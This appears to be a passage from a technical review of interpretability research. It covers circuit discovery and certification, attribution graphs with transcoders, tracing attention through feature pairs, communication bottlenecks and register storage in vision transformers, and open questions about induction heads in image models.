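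The decisions to keep or reject an edge then hold, with 99.9% confidence, for up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

If someone edits r prompts, a random subset leaves out all of them with probability pʳ. The search then gets the same prompts as before, so the edits can change an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five would require p to be about 0.9, so the search would have to work with about a tenth of the prompts at a time.

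In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search method, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary ones with fewer edges: 58% fewer on the Mary sentences, 38% fewer on a harder version and 75% fewer on the task about years. When the harder version was tested on prompts from a different distribution, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. The 1,000 repetitions took about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because they can reuse stored passes.

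These comparisons use the best settings for each task, and accuracy is a loose measure because a circuit counts as accurate when it ranks the right name higher, even if its logit difference is much smaller than the model's. The certified circuits are still large. The one for the Mary sentences keeps about 13% of the edges, or roughly 4,200, while Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

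A stable circuit also isn't necessarily unique. In the OR gate, ACDC deletes whichever head it visits first, regardless of the prompts, so certification would confirm an arbitrary choice. If a search instead picked each head in about half of the runs, the method would abstain on both, and the circuit would no longer produce the behaviour.

### Returning several circuits

One response is to have the search return several plausible circuits instead of one. Researchers could then separate the edges that appear in every good circuit from those that can replace each other, and draw firm conclusions only from the first group. Edge pruning already makes this possible, since each random seed gives another candidate circuit.

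The shared edges may not be enough to produce the behaviour, though. In CodeLlama, Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with examples and another for prompts with instructions, which shared 653 edges. On prompts with examples, the shared edges alone reached 68.25% accuracy, compared with 87.25% for the full circuit for those prompts. A list of every alternative circuit could also become very long, since ten independent OR gates would give 1,024 equally small and faithful circuits.

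Such a list can also mislead. For the OR gate, listing two one-head circuits would wrongly suggest that the model uses either one head or the other, when both are active in the intact model. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit to be relatively unique if it is faithful and also complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues test completeness by measuring the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be close to 0. For either one-head circuit it is 1, because the other head can still perform the task alone, so only the circuit with both heads passes. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test that compares the circuit with the full model under many random ablations, but this takes a lot of computation, and Hanna and colleagues consider it unclear how to choose the ablations.

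## Finding what one layer passes to another

An edge in a circuit connects two components but doesn't specify what passes between them. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly send a position, but this took extra patching experiments designed for that one circuit. There are two more general approaches. One looks for the few directions in the residual stream that an earlier component writes to and a later head reads. The other describes the stream in terms of features, which are directions that people can often interpret, such as one that is active when a text is about Texas.

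### Splitting heads into single directions

The composition score that Elhage and colleagues used compares two whole weight matrices. It worked in their two-layer model, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found it very noisy in GPT-2 small. Heads that work together in the Mary circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became much clearer when they first split each matrix using the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple parts:

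W_OV = Σₖ σₖ uₖᵀ vₖ

The row vectors uₖ and vₖ have length 1, and the number σₖ sets the strength of part k. This part takes the dot product of the head's input with uₖ, multiplies it by σₖ and writes that amount of vₖ, so it can pass on only a single number. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts, because its values have 64 entries. For one part, the Q-composition score with a later head simplifies to:

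‖vₖ W_QK‖ / ‖W_QK‖

This measures how strongly the later head's queries can respond to the direction vₖ. In one S-inhibition head, a single part had a match score with a name mover head five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part.

Merullo and colleagues then deleted these parts from the weights, one at a time. They measured how much more the name mover attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting one part out of 64 generally reduced this gap by 7 to 14%, although it had little effect in one of the four heads.

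They also replaced a head's whole output with a chosen amount of vₖ. A large positive amount made the name mover avoid the name in one position, and a large negative amount the name in the other, whatever the names were. This edge therefore carries something close to a single number that encodes "first" or "second".

The same channel seems to matter for longer lists. In another task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied three of the parts together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the name mover attend to different places in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. For lists of three, choosing the region that matched the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channel controls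 which object the model picks, but the method can't be used to fix the model's errors because it requires knowing the answer.

In GPT-2 small, no single part of the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head stood out. A single number can distinguish two positions but can't identify one of 50,000 tokens, so K-composition probably needs many directions at once.

### Explaining a single attention weight

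The weights show which channels a model could use, but not which ones it uses on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from one case of a head attending from position i to position j and apply the same decomposition to W_QK. Leaving out the division by √d_k, the score becomes:

xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(xⱼ · vₖ)

A high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because other positions may score just as high. Franco and Crovella therefore explain the difference between the score for j and the average score of the other positions. In START A B C A, this relative score for B is 5 − 0 = 5. They look for the smallest set of directions that accounts for it, then for the smallest set of earlier components that wrote along those directions. This requires no second prompt and no patching. The sets of directions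 are consistently small, and some carry control signals that make a head attend to the first token when its usual function doesn't apply.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method by working with the attention weight itself. They treat each earlier component's output along each direction as a separate signal, rank the signals with integrated gradients, and remove them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the toy example, removing the previous-token head's signal from the keys would lower the attention on B from 0.974 to 0.2.

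For Mary-type sentences in Gemma-2 2B, the refinement cut the average number of edges in a circuit from 7,086 to 215. The method can also handle rotary embeddings, unlike that of Merullo and colleagues. It rotates the token vectors before applying a single QK matrix for each head.

To label each signal, Franco and colleagues gave a language model the texts in which the signal was strongest and asked for a short description. They then tested whether a model acting as judge matched the description to those texts more often than to random ones. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass it.

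Signals can also differ when the components are the same. On Mary-type sentences in four languages, the models reused components but often sent language-specific signals between them. A circuit described only by its heads and edges would not show this difference.

Singular vectors depend only on the weights, so they need not each correspond to a single concept. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead use the statistics of queries and keys to find low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. A head's attention score is high when features in the query and the key align within these parts.

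Some of what a head writes may be much the same in any text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) estimates this typical content by averaging a head's attention between pairs of vocabulary tokens over a corpus. The rest depends on context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average did not change the loss on real text. The heads and their averages diverged around the time induction began, as one would expect, since induction depends on context.

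### Replacing MLPs with features

None of these methods explains what happens inside an MLP. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that has many more units, only a few of which are active at once:

z = f(x W_enc + b)

MLP(x) ≈ z W_dec + c

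Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the function f sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping few features active. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP, so similar features often reappear layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

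MLPₗ(x) ≈ Σₘ zₘ W_dec(m→l), summed over layers m up to and including l

This makes the explanations shorter, but it also makes the substitute's structure less like the original's. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed the repeated steps. If the real model does repeat these steps, the shorter explanation is wrong about how it works.

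Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

These errors build up when a transcoder replaces every MLP at once. The 18-layer model then kept its original top prediction on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, however, because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

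### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features on one prompt contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Replace each MLP with transcoder features, and add an error node for whatever they get wrong on this prompt. The output is then exactly the original model's.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on the prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes.
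3. Compute every contribution from a source s to a target t as aₛ × w(s→t), where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a linear weight.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Change some features in the original model, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The weight in step 3 is the sum of the weights of all the direct routes from the source to the target. The weight of a route through one attention head is the attention weight times dₛ W_OV eₜᵀ, where dₛ is the direction the source writes and eₜ is the direction the target reads. If the source has an activation of 2, the attention weight is 0.5 and dₛ W_OV eₜᵀ is 0.8, the route adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 to the target's input.

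Pruning has to account for indirect influence too. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and scale the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1. With these numbers in a matrix N, the total influence over paths of every length is:

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The default pruning settings typically remove about nine tenths of the graph's nodes while lowering the explained share of behaviour by only 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

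Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A shorter path skips the Texas features, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a more direct association at the same time.

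The interventions supported the two-step path. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and the model output other state capitals instead. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

### How reliable the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

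Tracing fails on some prompts because the features don't cover them. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretable content, so where they dominate, the graph can't trace the computation any further back.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can see how a feature responds to every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as the many varieties of refusal.

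Even with good labels, the replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

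The interventions are weaker evidence than they first appear because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects before that layer match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Barez and colleagues report a wider call for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. A prediction of a specific output, such as "Sacramento", meets that standard better than a count of the explanations a researcher finds satisfying.

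### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention makes the contributions easy to calculate, but it also removes the step that defines induction. An attribution graph for START A B C A attributes the prediction only to B and leaves out both As, as does relevance propagation with constant attention weights.

Testing the graph wouldn't reveal the omission either, because Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions. Suppressing features of the first A would leave the head attending to B as before.

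Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. They acknowledge that earlier work on two-layer models explained this better.

The omission affects more than copying. When Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless.

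### Pairs of features behind an attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in the missing step. They use sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the vector they receive instead of an MLP's output. This writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions, plus a constant and an error. Suppose the query position has features with activations aᵢ and directions qᵢ, and the key position has features with activations bⱼ and directions kⱼ. Apart from the constants, errors and the usual scaling, the attention score is then:

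score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ W_QK kⱼᵀ)

Each term belongs to one pair of features. In the toy example, the whole score of 5 comes from pairing "the current token is A" at the final position with "the previous token was A" at B.

The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. Between two distant layers, information can pass through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues connect features only in adjacent layers. The part of an edge that head h carries from source s to target t is:

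aₛ aₜ (vₛ W_OV vₜᵀ) × (attention weight of h from t's position to s's position)

Here vₛ and vₜ are the two features' directions. With this choice, the graph no longer replaces the MLPs with transcoders, so contributions that pass through an MLP are not linear and may be valid only near the original prompt.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the last position search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles specifically. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model began to predict common aunts' names instead. They had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

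In the earlier step, attention heads record at "Sally" that "Aunt" came before it. These heads match a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". A textbook previous-token head would attend by position, whatever the words. But the analysis left out positional information, so position may matter here too.

In a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches occur at once. When the model continues "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature at the last position matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Independently, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little.

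The first match is ordinary induction, while the second is closer to the matching of abstract features that Olsson and colleagues suspected but could not confirm from the weights. A real head can add up several kinds of match, which may be why the simple two-head account explained so little in Redwood's tests. This evidence comes from only two prompts, however, and Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to have other roles elsewhere.

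The method can also reveal computations that depend on which head attends. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Changing yellow to red in the queries of these heads switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

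The pairs explain only the score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. Finding the important pairs still takes manual inspection, and their number grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs. In the multiple-choice example, the pairs showed that heads attend to an option because it carries a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model computed that feature.

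### Tools available in 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for building attribution graphs on popular open-weight models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, uses pretrained transcoders and lets users view a graph and test it by changing features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

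Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computation and storage. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained one with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Storing the model's activations for this run would have taken about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4. Their transcoders for this model and GPT-2 explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs. The library still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list explaining it as future work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that takes both images and text, and it also freezes attention.

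Franco and colleagues' method needs no additional training, only the original model and one forward pass. They applied it to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin". Their trace follows information about "state" to the word "containing", which a later head then matches with "Dallas". This explains attention that an attribution graph would take as given. But the edges in their trace lead only into attention heads, so if an MLP turns Dallas into Texas, the trace can include the MLP's output but can't explain how the MLP produced it.

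## How image patches exchange information

Most of the methods so far start from a trained language model and look for the connections that matter. Murphy instead trained vision transformers in which every message between image patches adds to the loss. These models send information only where it improves classification enough to offset the added loss, and an analyst can directly read how much they send.

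### A cost for every message

Only attention moves information between image patches, so Murphy put a noisy bottleneck on the output of every head in a ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers with three heads each and a 192-dimensional residual stream. Each of the 36 bottlenecks works as follows:

1. The head computes its update for an image patch as usual.
2. A small encoder network converts the update into the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, for each dimension of the bottleneck.
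3. The model draws a random message z from this distribution.
4. A decoder network converts z back into an update, which goes into the residual stream.

The cost of a message is the KL divergence between its distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one dimension, this is:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every update, the cost is 0 and z is pure noise. A mean of 1 with the same amount of noise costs 0.5 nats. Averaged over many image patches, the cost is an upper bound on the information that z carries about the head's update. Training then minimises:

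L = L_class + β × (sum of KL over all heads and image patches)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and β sets how heavily communication is penalized. The model averages the final vectors of all image patches, so it can still classify images when the patches don't communicate. Each patch then contributes to the classification independently.

Because the bottleneck comes after the attention step, the number of nats reflects both what a head copies and where it attends, whereas attention rollout uses only where it attends. The number may overstate how much patches exchange, because a head can also attend to the patch it is updating, and some of the nats then carry that patch's own content. It also doesn't show which patch a message came from.

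### How much communication helps

Murphy trained the models on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A model with no attention reached 69.2% accuracy, and an unmodified one reached 78.2%. Sending about one nat of information for every ten patches, or roughly 20 nats for a whole image, added 1 to 2 percentage points. Sending about one nat per patch added around 2 more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the information sent, so later gains required far more information than early ones.

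Most of the accuracy therefore comes from local evidence, at least with only 100 classes. Without communication, the top predictions of the image patches in a single picture often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, yet the average prediction still tended to be right. As communication became easier, the patches' predictions became more similar and less extreme.

A high β also stops most heads from sending much information. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent an appreciable amount, compared with four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all of them at β = 0.01. The head active at β = 10 was in the last layer, and its message was effectively one signed number. Image patches with strongly negative values tended to be part of a repeated pattern, so Murphy suspected that the head signals repetition.

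To test this, Murphy copied a random patch from each of 1,024 pictures into 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same picture. More copies lowered the number further, and the head's attention map highlighted the copies. One of the four active heads at β = 4 responded the same way, while another showed no consistent effect. With two other random seeds, the only active head at β = 10 again seemed to respond to repetition.

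This head resembles the duplicate-token heads in the Mary circuit, which signal that a name has occurred before. But the evidence comes from small models that Murphy trained with a bottleneck, in a separate run of 1,000 epochs for each value of β. The bottleneck changes what a model learns, so an ordinary vision transformer may not contain the same head. Murphy compared the messages of different heads and found a weaker version of the repetition signal at β = 4 and β = 1. Otherwise, the four heads at β = 4 had few close counterparts among the fourteen at β = 1, so it is unclear how far findings from the simplest models apply to ordinary ones.

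### Judging whether two objects are the same

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied a more demanding kind of comparison in larger, pretrained models. They fine-tuned vision transformers on two tasks. In the first, the model classifies a picture by whether its two simple objects match in both shape and colour. In the second, the picture contains two pairs of objects, and the model classifies it by whether both pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as "same", and so do two mismatched pairs.

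The main model was the image half of CLIP, which was trained by matching pictures to captions but takes only a picture as input. It scored at least 97% on both tasks. In its early layers, the patches of an object attended mostly to other patches of the same object, and this attention peaked in layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 5 or 6, and on the second task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the attention within objects the perceptual stage and the later attention between objects and pairs the relational stage.

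Attention patterns alone can mislead, so the researchers also intervened on the model's internal activations. They trained a method to find the parts of the residual stream that encode an object's colour and its shape, then swapped one of these between pictures. In the early layers, giving one object the other's colour could change the model's answer from "different" to "same" without disturbing shape. From layer 5 on, these swaps succeeded no more often than chance, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.

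The comparison also worked on some colours and shapes that the model had never encountered. The model often answered "same" when both objects were given the same artificial vector, made by adding the vectors of two real colours. Blends of two colours worked less well, and random vectors failed completely. The comparison therefore extends beyond a memorised list of matching objects, but not to arbitrary vectors. Matching is easier in this respect for an induction head on random tokens, since each token's embedding is familiar from training.

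On the second task, from about layer 5 to the end of the model, a linear classifier could tell whether a pair matched by reading the residual stream. Adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5 reversed the model's answer for that pair, but adding it in deeper layers did not. The information was still in the residual stream after the model had stopped using it, at least in those positions.

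Not every model develops these stages. DINO, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, did not show them on the second task. A model that Lepori and colleagues trained from scratch had almost no heads that attended within one object. It scored 76.5% on the first task, and a similar model was at chance on the second. Adding a loss that rewards attention in the expected order raised the first score to 93.9%. On the second task, the model also needed a loss that separates shape from colour, and it scored 94.1% with both losses. The stages evidently help, although on the first task the loss that separates shape from colour was enough by itself.

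These results describe an order of processing but don't identify the circuit of heads and MLPs that carries it out, which the team left to future work. The team fit each object within one or four image patches to make it easier to follow.

After layer 6, the objects' image patches attended almost entirely to the background. Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may have moved there. But attention carries information to the position that attends, so this pattern shows the objects' patches receiving information from the background rather than sending it there. They could even be receiving almost none, as with attention to the separator token in BERT.

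### Background image patches as storage

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that some models store information in the background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, most image patches ended with a vector shorter than 100, but 2.37% had one longer than 150. These long vectors occurred where an image patch looked much like its neighbours, as in a plain background.

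To find out what the long vectors encode, the team trained linear classifiers on one vector at a time:

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary image patch | Image patch with a long vector | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | Not tested |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

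The vector for a patch of empty sky may therefore hold little information about where the patch is but a lot about which aircraft is in the picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their vectors to store information about the whole image. In DINOv2, this happened only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after the first third of training. It also happened in two other kinds of model at a smaller size, but not in the original DINO.

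They then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The long vectors disappeared from the image patches. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of a method for locating objects without labels from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark, though adding them to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, lowered the score slightly.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten MLP neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to an image patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, which moved the long vectors to that patch. The same method could move them to a blank token added after training. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs these neurons.

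These neurons act on one position at a time, so attention must bring the information about the whole image to a patch of sky. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) identifies the class token as one source. In a 24-layer DINOv2, the positions that would later store this information first attended strongly to the class token, with average weight peaking at 0.40 in layer 15. The vectors at these positions grew sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to these positions around layers 18 to 20.

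Ma and colleagues then limited how much attention image patches could give the class token, leaving the class token's own attention alone:

| Highest weight allowed | Average length of storage vectors | Average length of other background vectors | Class token's attention to storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

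The graded response is good evidence that reading from the class token causes much of the growth. Even when this reading was blocked, the storage vectors were more than twice as long as the others, so something else contributes. The table reports length and attention but not what the vectors encode.

A simplified model shows how image patches could come to resemble the class token by repeatedly reading from it. The model has no MLPs or normalisation, and the class token's vector keeps the same direction. Suppose every image patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention. Then the largest distance between an image patch's vector and the class token's, relative to the length of the class token's vector, shrinks in each layer to at most 1 − ε/2 of its previous value. With ε = 0.4, at most a third of the distance remains after five layers. This would affect every image patch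 equally, so it doesn't explain why only a few become storage. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues describe may make that selection.

Information in these models can therefore travel in a loop, from an object to the class token, then to a piece of background and back to the class token. An attention heat map would highlight the background, even though the evidence came from the object. Murphy's models have no class token, so this loop can't occur in them.

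It is less clear how common storage is, partly because the definition varies. Darcet and colleagues chose their length cutoff of 150 by hand for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model, which guarantees that every model has some. The model in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) processes several pictures together and uses registers in each one to exchange information between them.

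### Do image-only models have induction heads?

Murphy's repetition head attends to matches, whereas an induction head attends to the tokens that followed them. Language has several properties that make this extra step useful, and image classification lacks most of them. Models that generate images token by token fall in between.

| | Language model | Image classifier | Token-by-token image generator |
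|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Each token has one successor | Each image patch has neighbours on several sides | Usually row by row |
| Training target | Next token | Label for the whole image | Next image token |
| Exact matches | Common | Rare, because image patches are continuous | Possible, but a small shift can change the tokens |
| Repeated sequences | Names and phrases recur | Textures and objects recur approximately | Long token sequences rarely recur across images |

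Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in the *Prisma* toolkit paper that vision models are rarely trained on next-token prediction. A classifier therefore gets no direct reward for copying the patch next to a matching one.

A vision transformer may still have the parts of an induction circuit. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) averaged attention maps over 5,000 images, after shifting each map to put the attending patch at the centre. In all six vision transformers compared, which were trained in very different ways, some heads attended to a spot at a fixed distance and direction from the attending patch, such as just to its left. These heads are the closest known counterpart of previous-token heads. Walmer and colleagues believe that vision transformers need them to detect whether two features are adjacent in a particular arrangement, which older convolutional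 networks can do by design.

If an offset head copied information from each image patch's left neighbour into that image patch's vector, a later head could attend from one image patch to another whose left neighbour resembles the first. This would be K-composition, as in text. It could help a model fill in a missing part of a brick wall, though the missing image patch would first need information from its own left neighbour to form the query. But the attention maps don't show what the offset heads write or whether any later head uses it.

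Goldfarb's *hypothesis on composition circuits in vision transformers* proposes a related circuit in which one head collects information about an image patch's surroundings and a later head combines it in one place. Goldfarb compares this to induction, but the circuit would assemble nearby features without having to find an earlier match. Goldfarb had not yet looked for the later head.

In-context learning, at least, occurs in image-only models. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. Its prompt is a two-by-two grid with an example picture, the same picture after some change, a new picture and an empty square. If the change is from grey to colour, the model should fill the empty square with a coloured version of the new picture.

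Hojel and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted some of these averages while the model processed a new picture without an example. The model did the task better than it had with an example. The improvement came partly from the choice of where to insert the averages, which they trained to produce good pictures. These heads resemble the function-vector heads in language models more than induction heads, but the team did not test for induction, so the model may have both mechanisms.

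Induction heads seem most likely to appear in models that generate images token by token, because these models have an order, a next token to predict and a fixed vocabulary. Nobody seems to have published a test for induction heads in any image-only model, so the available evidence is indirect. *Understand Before You Generate* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) examined LlamaGen, which generates 256 tokens per image, and found that its heads attended mostly to nearby tokens and to the first token, which specifies what to draw. The paper also found that a slight change to a picture can produce completely different tokens, which would make exact matching unreliable.

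*Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) compared the tokens of several image models, including LlamaGen, with text. Nearly the whole vocabulary of image tokens appeared within the first 100 images, but longer sequences of them were often unique, whereas text repeats its phrases more. Less repetition might mean less pressure to learn induction, as Aoyama and colleagues found for text. However, Chan and colleagues counted repetition across a whole collection of images, while induction depends on repetition within one image, which could be plentiful in a picture of a tiled floor, for example.

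This evidence does not rule out induction heads, because a few heads that become active only when a sequence repeats would be easy to miss in attention maps of ordinary pictures. Testing with repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did for language models, avoids this problem. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head scoring above 0.3 as an induction head and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters.

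The same test would be easy to run on LlamaGen, whose 256 tokens form a 16-by-16 grid. One could fill the first eight rows with random tokens and repeat them in the last eight. The length of the repeated part would have to vary between trials, because otherwise a head that always attends 127 places back would get a perfect score without matching anything. A low score would not rule out heads that match similar but not identical tokens, and such matching may be more useful for images.

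Murphy's copying experiment would need only a small change to work on models that see the whole picture at once. Instead of pasting copies of one image patch, a researcher could copy two neighbouring patches together and check whether the first patch of one pair attends to the second patch of the other. Joseph and colleagues have released attention-only vision transformers with one to four layers, along with snapshots from their training. Researchers could use these to check whether the behaviour requires a second layer, as it does in text, and whether it appears suddenly.

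## Circuits recovered from vision transformers

Most searches for circuits in language models start with two prompts that differ by a word or two. Such pairs are harder to make from photographs, because an object covers many image patches, each made of continuous pixel values. Painting over those patches in black produces an image unlike any the model trained on, so the activations may reflect the black shape as well as the missing object.

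Żukowska and colleagues instead cut the object out of the image and fill the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting, so a zebra on grass becomes just grass. Because the background stays the same, the circuit search can't find connections that carry only background cues, even if the model relies on them. Lepori and colleagues aligned their objects with the image patches for a related reason, since methods from language research usually assume discrete, meaningful inputs.

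The number of tokens also makes circuits in vision transformers harder to trace. Circuit studies of language models often use prompts of 10 to 20 tokens, while ViT-Base splits an image into 196 patches. A graph with a node for every feature at every position would be unreadable, so researchers usually sum or average over positions and lose the information about where in the image each feature was active. Joseph and colleagues also needed more active features per position, about 500 or more for an image patch in CLIP compared with 12 to 74 for a token in GPT-2 small. This may be partly because their version of CLIP has only about 50 patches, so each one covers more of the image.

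Attention is also dense, since every image patch can attend to every other. Murphy's bottlenecks reduce this exchange between patches during training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead takes an already trained language model and makes its attention sparse with further training, after which the circuit for the Mary sentences is much simpler. That result is for text, and it describes the retrained model rather than the original one.

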